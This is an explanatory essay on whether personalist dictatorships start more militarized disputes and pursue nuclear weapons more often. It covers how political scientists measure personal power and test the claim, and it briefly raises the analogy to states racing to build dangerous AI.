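# Personalist Autocracies and Risky Foreign Policy: Evidence on War, Nuclear Weapons and Racing Toward Dangerous AI

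## What personalist rule is and what the research claims

A personalist regime is an autocracy in which one leader controls appointments, the security forces and policy, and no party or officer corps can reliably check or remove that leader. Libya under Muammar Qaddafi and Iraq under Saddam Hussein are standard examples. Since the early 2000s, political scientists have claimed that such regimes start more military conflicts than other autocracies do, lose more of the conflicts they fight, and try more often to build nuclear weapons.

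Jessica Weeks, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin and a central figure in this research, made all three claims in *Jessica Weeks*, a 2018 interview in her university's alumni magazine, On Wisconsin. She argues that a ruler whom nobody inside the regime can punish does not have to worry that colleagues will object to a reckless war or throw him out after a lost one. He also suffers less, in her account, when other countries respond to a weapons programme with sanctions and isolation. Among autocracies, she ranks regimes run by party elites as the most peaceful and places those run by military officers between them and personalist regimes.

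These claims describe averages across many regimes, so a particular personalist ruler can be peaceful and a particular ruling party belligerent. The nuclear claim is also only about pursuing weapons. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, cites research showing that personalist dictators are more likely than others to pursue the bomb but less likely to get it.

### What makes a regime personalist

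In *How Dictatorships Work*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz define an autocracy as a country without fair and reasonably competitive elections for those who govern. Such governments vary greatly, and scholars of personalism distinguish them by the relationship between the leader and the people just below him. In *Personalism in Democracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2021) list the signs of personalism in the security services and the ruling party: whether the leader controls major appointments and promotions, whether he commands these bodies personally, and whether he created them. Their examples of personalist rulers are Qaddafi, Idi Amin in Uganda and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, whose policies followed their whims.

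Leaders have to work to keep that position, and Way and Weeks (2012) describe the usual methods in a draft of *Making it Personal*. Personalist dictators often use secret police and several overlapping military and paramilitary forces to spy on and coerce opponents inside and outside the regime. They fill important offices with relatives or with people too obscure to pose a threat. Qaddafi reorganised whole institutions from time to time to stop rivals from building a power base in any of them.

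Turkey after the 1980 coup is an example of rule by an officer corps. The high command planned the coup, and the generals at the War Academy voted on it. General Kenan Evren then governed through a National Security Council made up of the service chiefs and the commander of the gendarmerie. Geddes and colleagues explain that fellow officers can restrain a military dictator because each commands armed men, so they can credibly threaten to oust a leader who ignores them. The officers must also be able to promise their support in return for being consulted. The leaders of a divided army cannot do that, because their juniors may launch their own coup.

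In a party regime the check comes from senior officials, and it works only if the leader's hold on office depends on them. The Soviet Union after Stalin is the usual example. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the party leadership forced him to retire. Nobody could have done that to Stalin, though he led the same party. Way and Weeks therefore classify Stalin's Soviet Union as personalist despite its highly developed bureaucracy.

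So the existence of a ruling party is weak evidence about whether a regime is personalist. Zambia's United National Independence Party dominated the country's government until 1991, but its leader, Kenneth Kaunda, chose the members of its executive committee himself until 1967, and he took personal control of the committee again when it split along ethnic and regional lines. Geddes and colleagues conclude more generally that people a dictator has picked cannot limit his decisions. The definition doesn't cover brutality, length of rule or ideology, so a personalist ruler can be less brutal than a committee that runs a dictatorship.

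### How researchers test the claims

Wars between states are too rare for much statistical analysis, so most studies of who starts conflicts count militarized disputes, which are smaller and more common. In a militarized dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses military force explicitly directed at another state's government, official representatives, forces, property or territory. The Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to catalogue international conflict, keeps the standard list, *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, which covers 1816 to 2014. Disputes range from verbal threats to combat, and most fall far short of war. A finding that personalist regimes "start more conflicts" is therefore mainly about threats, troop movements and clashes. In Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, a set of reviews of Weeks's book *Dictators at War and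 Peace*, Hein Goemans makes the related point that one state alone can start a dispute but not a war.

Initiation means being the first state in a dispute to threaten or use force. The initiator is not necessarily to blame. If a country cuts off its neighbour's water and the neighbour responds by massing troops on the border, the neighbour is the initiator. Recording who moved first is still far better than recording only who took part, since a regime may have a long record of conflict partly because other states start disputes with it. In 2002 Mark Peceny, Caroline Beer and Shannon Sanchez-Terry found that pairs made up of a democracy and a personalist dictatorship were especially likely to have disputes, and argued that the democracies were the challengers. Reiter and Stam (2003), in *Identifying the Culprit*, objected that the study had not identified the initiator and so could not support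 that argument. Macdonald (2025), in *A new book asks*, reports that a 2025 book by Madison Schramm argues that liberal democracies are more likely to attack authoritarian regimes when they view them as personalist.

To track who did what to whom, researchers use the directed pair-year, which covers one state's behaviour toward one other state in one year. Iraq toward Kuwait in 1990 is one row in the data and Kuwait toward Iraq in 1990 is another, but only the Iraqi row contains an initiation. Researchers then test whether initiations are more common in rows where the potential attacker is a personalist regime, after accounting for factors such as the two states' relative strength and the distance between them.

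With one row per directed pair of countries per year, a world of 100 countries produces 9,900 rows a year and 495,000 over half a century, nearly all of them for years of peace. Goemans regards this as a weakness because regime type changes slowly, so adding a row for every year inflates the number of observations and makes the estimates look more certain than they are. A single dictator who rules for 30 years and faces 99 other states accounts for 2,970 rows. Statistical corrections for correlated rows help, but they don't increase the number of rulers in the data.

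Many of the results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happened divided by the number in which it did not. If personalist regimes could have started a dispute in 1,000 pair-years and did so in 20, their odds of starting one are 20/980, or about 0.0204. If party regimes also could have started one in 1,000 pair-years and did so in 10, their odds are 10/990, or about 0.0101. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, which is about 2. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

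Doubled odds can sound dramatic even when the risk is small. In this example, the personalist regimes still left their neighbours alone 98 percent of the time. When an event is common, the odds ratio also exaggerates how much more often it happens in one group than in another. If one group of states loses 60 wars in 100 and another loses 40, the odds ratio is 2.25, but the first group loses only 1.5 times as often. Studies of nuclear programmes often use a similar measure, the hazard ratio, which compares the yearly risk that something happens for the first time. Small yearly risks add up over time. A 1 percent yearly risk becomes about 26 percent over 30 years, and a 2 percent yearly risk becomes about 45 percent.

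The result then depends on which cases the researcher compares. A pooled comparison includes differences between countries, so a researcher can mistake a lasting feature of a country for an effect of its ruler. In an invented example covering 40 years, country A lies on a contested border and starts a dispute every five years, whoever governs it. A personalist ruler holds power for half the period and a party for the other half. Country B is a remote island under constant party rule and starts a dispute every 20 years. Across both countries, there are 4 disputes in 20 years of personalist rule and 6 in 60 years of party rule. The personalist rate is twice as high, even though country A starts disputes equally often under both kinds of rule.

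A within-country comparison, called a fixed-effects model in statistics, avoids this error by comparing each country, or each pair of countries, with itself at other times. Country A would show no difference between its two periods. Country B never changed its form of rule, so it does not help estimate the effect of such a change, and the estimate rests on fewer cases. The method also does not rule out other causes that change at the same time as the regime. For example, a leader may gather power because a war is coming, and concentrated power and war will then occur together even if the power did not cause the war.

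### From democracies to kinds of dictatorship

Research on regimes and war long focused on democracies. Immanuel Kant and others argued that democracies are more peaceful, and after the Cold War scholars spent two decades testing that idea. They used dictatorships as the comparison group, which, as Alex Weisiger remarks in Reiter and colleagues, lumped together Tsarist Russia, communist China and present-day Somalia. Barbara Geddes's data set sorted autocracies by who held power in them, which allowed a finer comparison. Peceny and Butler (2004), in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes*, cited earlier work with her data in which single-party regimes tended to be somewhat more peaceful and personalist ones more prone to conflict. Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, then found that civilian autocracies with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies.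 In nuclear research, many studies had found that regime type hardly mattered. Way and Weeks (2014), in the published version of *Making It Personal*, replied that those studies had compared democracies with all other regimes at once and so had missed what was distinctive about personalist dictators. More recently, scholars have begun to doubt fixed labels. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) want researchers to study personalization as a process, the step-by-step concentration of authority in one executive. This matters for countries like China, which Weeks generally classed as a party-run regime after 1976 but which Frantz and colleagues described in 2021 as moving toward personalism under Xi Jinping.

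### Three views of the pattern

Weeks and those who follow her argue that unchecked power causes the risk-taking, because there is no domestic audience, meaning a group able to punish or remove the leader, to deter a bad gamble. Weeks adds that leaders who rise in personalist regimes tend to have traits that make them readier to use force. This complicates the causal claim, because if the same kind of person both seizes total control and starts conflicts, a personalist regime will be aggressive even if the missing checks contribute little.

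Other scholars suspect that the real cause of risky foreign policy is something that tends to accompany personal power, such as the ruler's character, a dangerous neighbourhood, or ideology. Weisiger notes that communist states account for more than 60 percent of the country-years in Weeks's category of civilian, elite-checked regimes. Marxist-Leninists who believed that history was on their side had a reason to avoid risky wars, so their caution might have owed more to doctrine than to elites who could constrain the leader. His preliminary test went against this idea, since the non-communist regimes seemed to drive the result, but he did not think the two explanations were easy to separate. Lai and Slater (2006), in *Institutions of the Offensive*, go further and argue that the field's preoccupation with personalization has distracted from more important institutions.

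A third view is that many personalist rulers are cautious. One reason to expect this comes from Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza, who argue that a leader who fears overthrow and punishment at home may find war a rational gamble, because victory could save him and defeat can hardly make things worse. A domestic audience can therefore push a leader into war, and a ruler whom nobody threatens lacks that motive. Age may matter too. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, a study of more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002, found that leaders generally become more likely to start and escalate disputes as they grow older, but that in personalist regimes the relative risk of conflict falls with age. A few belligerent rulers can also raise the average number of disputes above what is typical: if nine rulers start one dispute each and a tenth starts eleven, the average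 is two.

More than one of these views can be partly right, but their predictions differ. If unchecked power is the cause, a country should become more aggressive as its ruler gathers power, whereas if hostile neighbors are the cause, its behavior should stay much the same.

The answer also affects how much we can learn from past wars and weapons programmes about whether personalist rulers are more likely to race toward dangerous AI. Racing here means building very capable AI faster, and accepting a higher risk of catastrophe, in order to get ahead of rivals. There is no long history of such decisions, so the argument relies on analogy. It is strongest if personalist rulers gamble because nobody near them can refuse. It is much weaker if they fight over borders, which have no counterpart in AI, or if most of them avoid risks that could end their own rule.

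## How personal power is measured

To test whether a country becomes more aggressive as its ruler gathers power, researchers need to know how much power he had and when he got it. They can't observe this directly, so they infer it from evidence such as who appoints ministers, who commands the secret police and whether the ruling committee ever refuses the leader anything. Different teams have built quite different measures from this evidence.

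### Geddes's categories and Weeks's questions

Barbara Geddes sorted autocracies into personalist, single-party and military regimes, with hybrid labels for those that fitted more than one type. A regime here means a ruling group's whole period in power, which can span many leaders. The *Autocratic Regime Data Set*, which she later built with Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, covers more than 200 regimes in 122 countries between 1946 and 2010. It adds monarchies as another type.

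Geddes's categories give each regime one label throughout its existence. The Soviet Union is therefore a party regime under both Stalin and his successors, and so is Communist China under Mao. China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 counts as the act of a party regime, although Mao pushed it through despite his colleagues' doubts. Such mislabelling probably narrows the measured gap between party and personalist regimes, so it is unlikely to explain why studies using these categories found one. The greater limitation is that researchers cannot use a fixed label to compare different periods of the same regime, such as the Soviet Union under Stalin and under Leonid Brezhnev.

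Jessica Weeks wanted a measure that could change with the leader, so for *Strongmen and Straw Men* she chose eight questions about personal power from the yes-or-no questions behind Geddes's categories. A regime's score is the share of the eight answered yes, and a cutoff of 0.5 separates personalist regimes from those in which elites can check the leader. A second index measures the military's role in government and divides each group again, giving four types: the machine (civilian, checked by elites), the junta (military, checked by elites), the boss (civilian, personalist) and the strongman (military, personalist).

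The table below paraphrases the eight questions and gives illustrative answers for the Soviet Union under Stalin in 1950 and under Brezhnev in 1970. The answers are not Weeks's own codes.

| Question | 1950 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Does access to high office depend on the leader's personal favour? | Yes | No |
| Do country specialists regard the politburo, or its equivalent, as a rubber stamp? | Yes | No |
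| Does the leader personally control the security forces? | Yes | No |
| If there is a ruling party, does the leader choose most of its politburo? | Yes | No |
| Does the first leader's successor or heir apparent come from his family, clan, tribe or minority ethnic group? | No | No |
| Has the leader disrupted the normal military hierarchy or created new forces loyal to himself? | Yes | No |
| Has the regime killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from other regions or ethnic or religious groups? | Yes | No |
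| Has the regime shut the officer corps out of most decisions? | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | **7/8 = 0.875** | **1/8 = 0.125** |

Most of the questions are easy to answer for the Soviet Union in 1950. In August of that year Stalin had two generals, Grigory Kulik and Vasily Gordov, shot after the secret police recorded them complaining about him. By 1970 Brezhnev was the most senior member of a leadership that had removed his predecessor and in which Alexei Kosygin, the head of government, had real influence. The last question is a weaker measure of personal power. The party kept soldiers out of politics under both men, so a regime with firm civilian control gets a yes whether or not one man dominates it.

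Changing any one of these answers would move the score by 0.125, which is too little to change either classification. Khrushchev is harder to classify. In 1957 he expelled his main rivals from the leadership, promoted supporters in their place and then dismissed his defence minister, Marshal Zhukov. A coder might reasonably answer yes to the first, fourth and eighth questions, for a score of 0.375, and one more yes would put him on the dividing line. The full index shows how close he was to that line, but a study that uses only the four types puts Khrushchev in 1960 in the same category as Brezhnev in 1970.

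### A score for every year

Geddes, Wright and Frantz then replaced their own categories with a score that can change every year, covering 4,591 regime-years. It also rests on eight indicators. Five concern coercion and appointments. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, a study of how dictators gain power after failed coups, summarizes these five. They record whether the dictator personally controls the security apparatus, whether he controls appointments to high office, whether he has created a paramilitary group, whether loyalty alone decides promotions, and whether he purges the military. The other three record whether he controls the party's executive committee, whether that committee merely approves his decisions, and whether he founded the party.

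Six of these closely resemble questions on Weeks's list. The two measures differ more in how they turn the answers into a number. Weeks averages them, so every yes counts the same. Geddes and colleagues use an item-response model, a technique from educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability, which can't be observed directly, from right and wrong answers. The model gives more weight to questions that better separate strong pupils from weak ones. Geddes and colleagues apply it to regimes, using the answers about each regime to estimate its leader's personal power.

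A common form of the model gives the probability of a yes to one question as

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the leader's unobserved power, b is the level of power at which a yes and a no are equally likely, and a describes how sharply the probability rises around that level. Suppose that a strong ruler has θ = 1, a weak one has θ = −1, and b is 0 for two questions. If a is 2 for the first question, the strong ruler produces a yes 88 percent of the time and the weak one 12 percent. If a is 0.5 for the second, the figures are 62 and 38 percent. A yes to the first question is then more than seven times as likely under the strong ruler, and a yes to the second only about 1.6 times as likely, so the first answer should count for much more.

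A computer finds the values of a, b and θ that together best account for the whole pattern of answers across all the regimes and years. The researchers then rescale θ to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.6 places a leader above one with 0.5 and below one with 0.7, but it doesn't mean that he holds 60 percent of the power.

The model assumes that each indicator means the same thing everywhere, which is doubtful for some of them. For example, a colonel who founds a party after a coup may be trying to escape the control of his fellow officers, or he may be offering civilians a share in power. Each score is also an estimate with a margin of error. Because there are only eight indicators, one changed answer can shift the score noticeably, and a small rise may reflect only how a coder interpreted a single purge.

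The regime data stop in 2010, two years before Xi Jinping became leader of the Chinese Communist Party and about a decade after Vladimir Putin first became president of Russia. Any claim about how personalist their rule has become since 2010 needs other evidence.

### How closely the measures agree

Wright (2021), in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, compared the yearly score with the older typologies and concluded that it provides unique information about change over time. That is a strength if the score is right, but it also means that the older measures do little to confirm it. Across all regimes, the yearly score has a correlation of 0.57 with Weeks's index and 0.39 with Geddes's personalist category, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When each regime is compared only with itself at other times, the correlation with Weeks's index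 falls to 0.21.

The two measures broadly agree about which regimes are personalist but hardly agree about when they became so. The squared correlations show that a straight-line relationship with one measure accounts for about 32 percent of the variation in the other across all regimes, and about 4 percent within them. The questions are too similar for a difference of concept to explain much of the disagreement. More probably, the coders dated the same changes differently, or one team recorded a gradual shift where the other recorded a change only when a new leader took over.

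The correlation of 0.21 matters because a within-country comparison uses only changes over time. Two researchers using different measures could test the same claim on the same countries and wars, yet rely on largely different episodes of rising and falling power. Random error in a measure also pulls its estimated effect toward zero. If both measures tracked the same thing, were equally noisy and made unrelated errors, a correlation of 0.21 would imply that only about a fifth of the movement within regimes was real, and a simple statistical model would find about a fifth of the true effect. Those assumptions are surely too simple, but the example shows why a weak within-country result can come from poor measurement as easily as from a false theory.

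Other data sets measure the relationship between a leader and his inner circle less directly. Polity, a long-running project that rates governments, has a scale of institutional constraints on the chief executive. V-Dem, which collects ratings from country experts, has an index of "presidentialism" based on factors such as the independence of courts, the legislature's ability to investigate the executive and the autonomy of election officials. These measures are better at separating open political systems from closed ones than at distinguishing among closed ones. The Soviet Union of 1970 had no independent courts or legislature, yet the leader's colleagues could remove him. Wright found that personalism is statistically unrelated to the usual measures of how democratic or autocratic a country is, so a low democracy rating is a poor substitute for a personalism score.

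Some researchers have used time in office instead. *An index of personal power*, an online review of such measures, describes one by Magaloni, Chu and Min that squares each leader's share of a regime's time in office and adds up the results. Two leaders who split the time equally give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a single leader gives 1. A regime's first leader therefore has the highest possible score until someone replaces him, even if a committee has just installed him and could easily remove him.

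The closest alternative to the yearly score comes from Sumner and Gandhi (2020), in *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies*. They start from the same problem, that dictators usually take office with the help of people who could also remove them, and they also use an item-response model. Their indicators focus more on political office, such as how many posts the ruler holds, whether close relatives hold office and where his party came from, while Geddes and colleagues give more weight to control of the security forces. Unlike Geddes and colleagues, Sumner and Gandhi smooth the scores within each leader's time in office, so that one unusual year has less effect. Their data run to 2008.

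### One finding under six measures

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) tests whether the choice of measure changes the results for economic growth. It examines whether personalist autocracies grow more slowly than "institutionalised" ones, where a party, an officer corps or some other body shares power. It defines personalism a little more loosely than most conflict research does, including rule by a small elite as well as by one person.

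By Sumner and Gandhi's measure, economies grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.31 percent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 percent in personalist ones between 1961 and 2010. A country that grows one percentage point faster each year for fifty years ends up with 64 percent more income. But poor countries may be more likely to have personalist rulers, so Blattman and colleagues compare each country with itself over time. They also adjust for worldwide changes in each year and, because regimes often change during economic crises, for income in the previous four years.

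They repeat the analysis with six measures, each reduced to a yes-or-no label. The table gives each label's correlation with the yearly score among autocracies. It also gives the estimated difference in national income per person between personalist and institutionalised autocracies in the first year after a change of regime.

| Measure | Main evidence | Correlation with yearly score | Income difference |
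|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and Gandhi | Posts held, relatives in office, freedom from party and military | 0.13 | −0.99% (significant) |
| Geddes category | One label for the whole regime | 0.43 | −0.64% |
| Yearly score | Security forces, appointments, party | n/a | +0.12% |
| Polity | Institutional constraints on the executive | 0.12 | +0.06% |
| V-Dem presidentialism | Courts, legislature, oversight bodies | 0.23 | +0.23% |
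| Veto players | Branches of government able to block policy | 0.17 | −0.86% (significant) |

The difference is significant on only two of the six measures. "Significant" means that a difference this large would rarely appear by chance if there were no real one. There is essentially no difference on the yearly score, which draws on the most direct evidence about a ruler's hold over soldiers and officials.

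Blattman and colleagues conclude that wherever autocracies do worse than democracies, the personalist ones account for it, which is a narrower claim than their title might suggest. Their results support this. Using other income data can also strengthen the finding, since the Geddes category then usually becomes significant. But with three of seven alternative income series, the V-Dem measure gives a significant result in the opposite direction, with personalist regimes growing faster than institutionalised ones. A researcher who tried only one measure could have reported a large growth penalty or none, depending on the measure.

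The correlations between the six measures of personalism are low, ranging from 0.12 to 0.46, while eight common measures of whether a country is an autocracy correlate with one another at 0.73 to 0.92. Political scientists largely agree on what a dictatorship is, but much less on how to recognise a personalist one. All six measures class Augusto Pinochet's Chile as personalist, with small differences over dates. They differ on China under Mao and on Iran under both the Shah and the ayatollahs. Even the two measures from Geddes and colleagues give different results for Iran.

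Some measures are more relevant than others to the debate on war. The main theory in that debate is about insiders who can punish a leader, so Weeks's index and the yearly score are closer to it than a count of legislative vetoes. A finding that holds under both the index and the yearly score would be much stronger than one that holds under only one of them. An important test of the link between personal power and conflict is therefore whether it holds when researchers switch measures.

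### Errors that could distort the link with war

Random coding errors usually make an effect look smaller. A coder's knowledge of how a ruler behaved abroad is a more serious problem because it can create an effect that isn't there. For example, a specialist deciding whether Saddam Hussein's ruling council was a rubber stamp knows that Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and that nobody in Baghdad stopped him, and may count this as evidence that nobody could. The invasion would then raise the personalism score that researchers later use to explain the invasion. If an equally dominant ruler had not invaded another country, the specialist would have had one less reason to call his council powerless.

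None of Weeks's eight questions concerns foreign policy, which limits the problem. Questions of fact, such as whether the leader created a new paramilitary force, also leave less room for hindsight than questions of judgement. Timing can still mislead, because a ruler may purge his generals after losing a war, and the purge will raise his score even though it followed the fighting. To address a similar worry about purges after failed coups, the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* repeats the analysis with the eight underlying indicators. Conflict researchers can do the same, or use only scores from before a dispute began.

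Automated scores still depend on the choice of indicators and on how much has been written about each leader. *Personalism in Dictatorships*, an undated online data set, scores 497 autocratic leaders on 11 indicators that a program extracts from constitutions, Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. Most of the indicators are signs of a personality cult, such as statues, a birthday holiday and a portrait on the currency, and none records who commands the security forces. For the indicators taken from Wikidata, the program also enters a zero when it finds no information, so a dictator can score low merely because he is little known. Starting a war can make a leader better known, which could raise his score even if he has no more personal power.

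The data also have gaps. Weeks's classification omits the first years of regimes, when a new leader often still depends on the people who put him in power and relations with neighbours may be tense. If new regimes tend to be both less personalist and more prone to conflict, leaving them out will make personal power look more dangerous than it is. Other measures have similar gaps. Blattman and colleagues point out that Polity gives no values for Congo in the years just after independence in 1960, or during its state collapse and war in the 1990s and early 2000s.

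Weeks's four types also leave out monarchies and theocracies, such as Saudi Arabia and Iran after 1979. Royal relatives can remove a king, even though monarchy may look like the purest case of one-man rule. In 1964, the same year the Soviet leadership removed Khrushchev, the Saudi royal family deposed King Saud and put his brother Faisal on the throne. Results for party, military and personalist regimes are of little help in estimating how often royal families restrain a king from going to war.

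## The case that unchecked rulers start more conflicts

The first research on personalist rulers and conflict studied pairs of governments. In *Dictatorial Peace?*, Peceny, Beer and Sanchez-Terry (2002) used Geddes's categories to test whether dictatorships of the same kind keep the peace with each other as democracies do. Peceny and his colleagues suspected that democracies started the conflicts between democracies and personalist dictatorships. Reiter and Stam considered each government in a pair as a possible challenger of the other, and found instead that personalist dictators were especially likely to challenge democracies, while democracies were not especially likely to challenge them.

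*Taking dyads seriously* (Minhas, Dorff and colleagues, 2022) reproduced Reiter and Stam's estimates. The odds of a personalist ruler starting a dispute with a democracy were about 2.8 times those for the study's comparison pairs. The ratio for a democracy starting a dispute with a personalist ruler was about 1.1, which could easily be chance. But Reiter and Stam also found that military and single-party regimes challenged democracies more often than democracies challenged them, so their result is partly about autocracies in general.

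Comparisons among autocracies distinguished personalist rulers more clearly. Peceny and Beer (2003), in *Peaceful Parties and Puzzling Personalists*, found that, compared with the norm for other pairs, single-party regimes were significantly less likely to start disputes with personalist dictatorships, while personalist dictatorships were somewhat more likely to start disputes with single-party regimes. Idi Amin's 1978 invasion of Tanzania, a one-party state, fits this pattern. Peceny and Butler then covered every combination of Geddes's types, including the hybrids. They found that single-party regimes started fewer disputes with many kinds of autocracy and were targeted less often, while personalist regimes started more and were targeted more often. The ruler may not be the only cause, because a regime that others often threaten may simply have hostile neighbours.

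### Two questions about a dictatorship

Those studies described a pattern but relied on fixed labels and did not explain its cause. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Jessica Weeks offered a new measure and an explanation. She argued that some dictators answer to people inside the regime, contrary to the common belief that only democracies hold leaders accountable for foreign policy. How cautious these dictators are depends, in her view, on two questions.

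Weeks considers two factors. The first is whether anyone can punish the leader, which her eight questions about appointments, security forces and purges are meant to detect. The second is how the people who could punish the leader view military force. Civilian officials tend to be sceptical of it, because a war can wreck the economy they manage and bring down the regime that employs them. Officers, in Weeks's account, learn in training to regard force as a routine tool of policy, to distrust diplomacy and to worry about the consequences of not acting.

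Combining the answers gives her four types. The table shows an example of each type and the number of country-years it has in her data. A country-year is one country in one year, so a ruler who lasts 20 years accounts for 20 of them.

| Type | Who can punish the leader | Example | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian officials | Soviet Union under Khrushchev | 717 |
| Junta | Fellow officers | Argentina in the early 1980s | 410 |
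| Boss | Nobody, in a civilian regime | Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 691 |
| Strongman | Nobody, in a military regime | Uganda under Idi Amin | 637 |

Bosses and strongmen together account for 1,328 of these 2,455 country-years, or 54 percent. Personalist rule was therefore typical of the autocracies she classified, so any claim about it has to apply to obscure rulers as well as Saddam and Amin. The number of rulers is still modest. If the average boss stayed in power for 15 years, the 691 country-years under bosses would represent only about 46 men.

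Weeks predicted that machines would start no more conflicts than democracies, because both have audiences that dislike unnecessary wars. She expected juntas to start more than either, because their leaders answer to other generals, who are comfortable with force. She also expected bosses and strongmen to start more than machines and democracies, but she was much less sure how they would compare with juntas, because under her theory both groups have reasons to be belligerent.

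Alexander Downes, a reviewer in the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, thinks Weeks's scheme leaves out civilian governments with powerful, independent armies. Weeks assumes that civilian elites are the ones who remove civilian leaders, but in many countries the army can too. A civilian government with such an army may be aggressive because officers threaten to oust leaders who resist their plans, or because the army can start a conflict without clear approval. Japan is one of Downes's examples. In 1931 officers of its army in Manchuria staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext to seize the region, while the cabinet in Tokyo tried to contain the fighting.

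This objection weakens the claim about machines more than the claim about personalist rulers. If armies push some regimes in the machine category toward war, those regimes raise the category's average rate of conflict, and machines with secure civilian control must be more peaceful than that average. But an outside observer could not then infer that a government is cautious merely because civilians run it collectively.

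### Why an unchecked ruler might fight more

Weeks argues that bosses and strongmen start more conflicts because of the kind of men who reach that position and how secure they are once in it. Many take power by coup, rebellion or purge, which gives them reason to believe that force works. They also tend to have larger ambitions. Saddam, for instance, wanted Iraq to lead the Arab world, and Kuwait's oil and coastline would have helped him achieve that. Losing a war is also less dangerous for them, since few people can remove them for it.

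A simple sum shows how each of these can lead to war. Let p be the leader's estimate of his chance of winning, W the value he places on victory, L what he would suffer personally from defeat, and C the cost of fighting whatever the result. He expects to gain from fighting if

pW − (1 − p)L − C > 0

A leader whose colleagues would throw him out after a defeat might have p = 0.6, W = 10, L = 20 and C = 1 (invented values). The sum is 6 − 8 − 1 = −3, so he keeps the peace. If nobody can throw him out and L falls to 5, the sum becomes 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 and he attacks. It also becomes 3 if L stays at 20 but his ambition raises W to 20 or his faith in force raises p to 0.8.

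Setting the sum to zero gives the chance of victory each leader needs before he will fight, which is (L + C) / (W + L). With the original values it is 21/30, or 70 percent. Lowering L to 5 reduces it to 6/15, or 40 percent. The safe ruler will therefore fight some wars he is more likely to lose than win, even if he is rational and well informed.

Only the change in L comes directly from the missing checks. The changes in W and p come from the leader himself, and he might bring them to any office. Checks can still matter, because colleagues who find they have promoted a risk-taker can overrule or replace him before he does much harm. Weeks stresses that personalist regimes have no predictable way of doing this. So even when a leader's temperament motivates a war, the lack of checks may allow it to happen.

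Independent evidence supports the part about violent careers. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, reviewed a book on how leaders' backgrounds affect their readiness to go to war. Experiences that raised the risk included taking power in a coup, fighting in a rebellion, and serving in the military without seeing combat. The traits that made a difference often mattered more in autocracies than in democracies, as one would expect if institutions limit how far leaders can act on their own inclinations.

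### What Weeks found

Weeks tested her predictions on directed pairs of states from 1946 to 1999. Her models use about 766,000 to 900,000 observations, depending on the controls. These include both states' military strength, whether either was a major power, whether they shared a border, how far apart their capitals were, how similar their alliances were, how much they traded and how long it was since their last dispute.

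The statistical method is logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a dispute. In simplified form the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁(machine) + b₂(junta) + b₃(boss) + b₄(strongman) + controls

Here p is the probability that the first state starts a dispute with the second that year, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each type in brackets equals 1 if the first state belongs to it and 0 otherwise. Democracies have a 0 for every type, so each coefficient compares one type with democracies. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio.

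The table gives the results with full controls. The 95 percent range, calculated from the standard errors in the appendix to *Taking Dyads Seriously*, shows roughly which odds ratios are compatible with the data if the model is right.

| Type, compared with democracies | Pooled coefficient | Odds ratio | 95% range | Within-pair coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | −0.46 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | −0.16 | 0.9 |
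| Junta | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.2 to 2.3 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| Boss | 0.65 | 1.9 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| Strongman | 0.83 | 2.3 | 1.8 to 3.0 | 0.29 | 1.3 |

In the pooled comparison, bosses have nearly twice the odds of starting a conflict that democracies do, and strongmen have more than twice the odds. Machines have lower odds than democracies, and the range for their odds ratio excludes 1. This is a stronger result than Weeks's own conclusion that machines are no more belligerent than democracies. Sharing a border matters far more than who governs, with a coefficient of 2.17 in the same model, or an odds ratio of almost nine.

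The comparison most relevant to personal power is between a boss and a machine, since both are civilian autocracies. Their coefficients differ by 0.65 − (−0.46) = 1.11, which gives an odds ratio of about 3. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has a 0.5 percent chance of starting a dispute with a particular neighbour in a given year. Tripling the odds gives a boss a chance of about 1.5 percent. If the yearly risk stays the same for ten years, the chance of starting at least one dispute is 4.9 percent for the machine and 14 percent for the boss.

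Figures for a single pair of countries understate the practical difference, because most countries have several neighbours. With five neighbours, each independently facing the same risk, the machine would have a 22 percent chance of starting at least one dispute in ten years, and the boss would have a 53 percent chance.

The within-pair model is a stricter test because it compares each directed pair only with itself, for example Iraq's conduct toward Iran under different Iraqi regimes. It excludes pairs in which the first state never started a dispute, since their record is the same under every kind of rule.

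The gap between bosses and machines narrows to 0.32 − (−0.16) = 0.48, an odds ratio of about 1.6. In the same example, the boss's yearly chance would be 0.8 percent instead of 1.5, and the ten-year chance just under 8 percent. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the pooled gap disappears once lasting differences between pairs are removed. Some of it probably reflected where bosses happened to rule. Some may have disappeared because errors in dating a ruler's rise distort comparisons over time more. The smaller estimate is the better guide to the effect of personal power itself, though it still relies on a measure that changes only when coders revise their answers about a regime. Wright's later re-test, with a score for every year, is a more direct test of the same question.

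The pooled results ease the worry that Weeks's four types leave out the unsettled first years of regimes. She includes a separate indicator for new and unstable regimes. Its coefficient is −0.31, so with the controls included, these regimes were if anything less likely to start disputes.

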